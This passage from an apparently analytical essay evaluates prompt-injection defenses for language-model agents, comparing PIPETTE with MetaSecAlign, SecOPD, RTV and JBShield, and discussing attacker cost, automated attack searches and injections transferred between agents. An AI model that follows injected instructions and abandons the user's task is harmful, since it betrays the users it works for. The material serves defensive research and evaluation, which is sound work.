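where s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and E, from 0 to 1, measures how well techniques already in the collection explain it. A reworded version of an old trick with E = 0.9 earns 0.1, while a new trick with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. The resulting collection was the largest of the three on both models and also gave the best protection in every set-up, so size alone can't be what weakened the agents trained on PISmith's injections. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the collections also differ in size and sampling, and the language model that assigns E has not been checked against human ratings.

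The complete PIPETTE system adds a training method that rewards or penalizes individual tokens, so that the agent learns to ignore an injection without abandoning the user's task. Supervised training on the same collection serves as the simpler baseline, as early-stopped PGD training did for TRADES. On Llama-8B, supervised training left two of 40 tasks hijacked under the worst of three attacks, and the complete system left one under the stronger of two searches. The two methods differed more in usefulness. The agent completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks undefended, 29.90% with supervised training, and 41.24% with the complete system. Most of the protection on this model seems to come from the collection, while the new training method mainly preserves the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks.

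The comparisons with rival defenses are less controlled because He and colleagues used the released versions of MetaSecAlign and another trained defense, SecOPD, each trained on its own data. PIPETTE had lower attack success rates than both, but showing how much of the lead comes from the method would require retraining all three on the same injections.

The attacks in these comparisons may also have been weak. MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but only 12.5% of the time here against a search of the same type. The undefended Llama-8B failed only 17.5% of the time, so MetaSecAlign's low rate is little evidence that its defense works. The search used a small attacking model with about 250 attempts per task. It could learn from the agent's responses, but its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE.

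The results on a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, are more informative because the same search hijacked 37 of 40 tasks without PIPETTE and 4 with it. Even for this model, all the training attacks came from a single round against the undefended model. He and colleagues acknowledge that one round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the agent has been hardened. Alternating rounds of attack and training would come closer to PGD training.

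### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. They accept a defense that relies on computational difficulty if, as with encryption, breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, but not if a cluster of graphics cards could break it in a day.

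Rando and colleagues describe the less demanding view that several imperfect protections, each of which stops some attacks, might together be secure enough in practice. A company that runs a chatbot can also limit queries and block suspicious accounts, which isn't possible when an attacker runs an image classifier on their own computer. For such a company, an attack that takes 50 times as many attempts may be much less of a threat.

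An attacker's effort can be measured in steps, but the usual figures can mislead. Derya and Sunar report that attacking RTV took 13 times as many steps per request as attacking JBShield. The difference per success is larger because attacks on RTV also succeed less often. The attacker used about 51,450 steps for seven successes against RTV, or 7,350 each. The average of 39.6 steps for JBShield can't include the 12 requests on which the search reached its limit of 600 without producing a candidate. With those included, the attacker used about 10,700 steps for 47 successes, or 227 each. By this estimate, each success against RTV took about 32 times as many steps.

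The cost of the best known attack is only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest possible one. A better attack can lower it, just as a better attack can lower measured robust accuracy. People may also be able to break a defense by hand for much less than an automated search would cost. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, prize money averaged $500 per challenge, and participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone.

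An attacker may also need to refine an attack only once. Zhang and colleagues took pages they had refined against one agent and showed them to agents built on two other models. Without further changes, the pages succeeded between 83.9% and 94.7% of the time on average, depending on the model and type of agent. Query limits don't help much if the attacker can refine the pages on a different system. Even a low success rate can be worthwhile at scale, since an injection that works 2.5% of the time would hijack 250 of every 10,000 agents that read it.

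The two standards therefore suit different claims. A defense said to stop prompt injection has to withstand an attacker with ample time and money, and most of those tested so far have not. Claiming that a defense makes attacks more expensive is legitimate if the evaluation includes the attacker's budget, successes at several budgets, and the cost of attacking the same model without the defense. The evaluation should also cover human attackers and attacks transferred from other systems, because either may be cheaper than the search the defender chose to measure.
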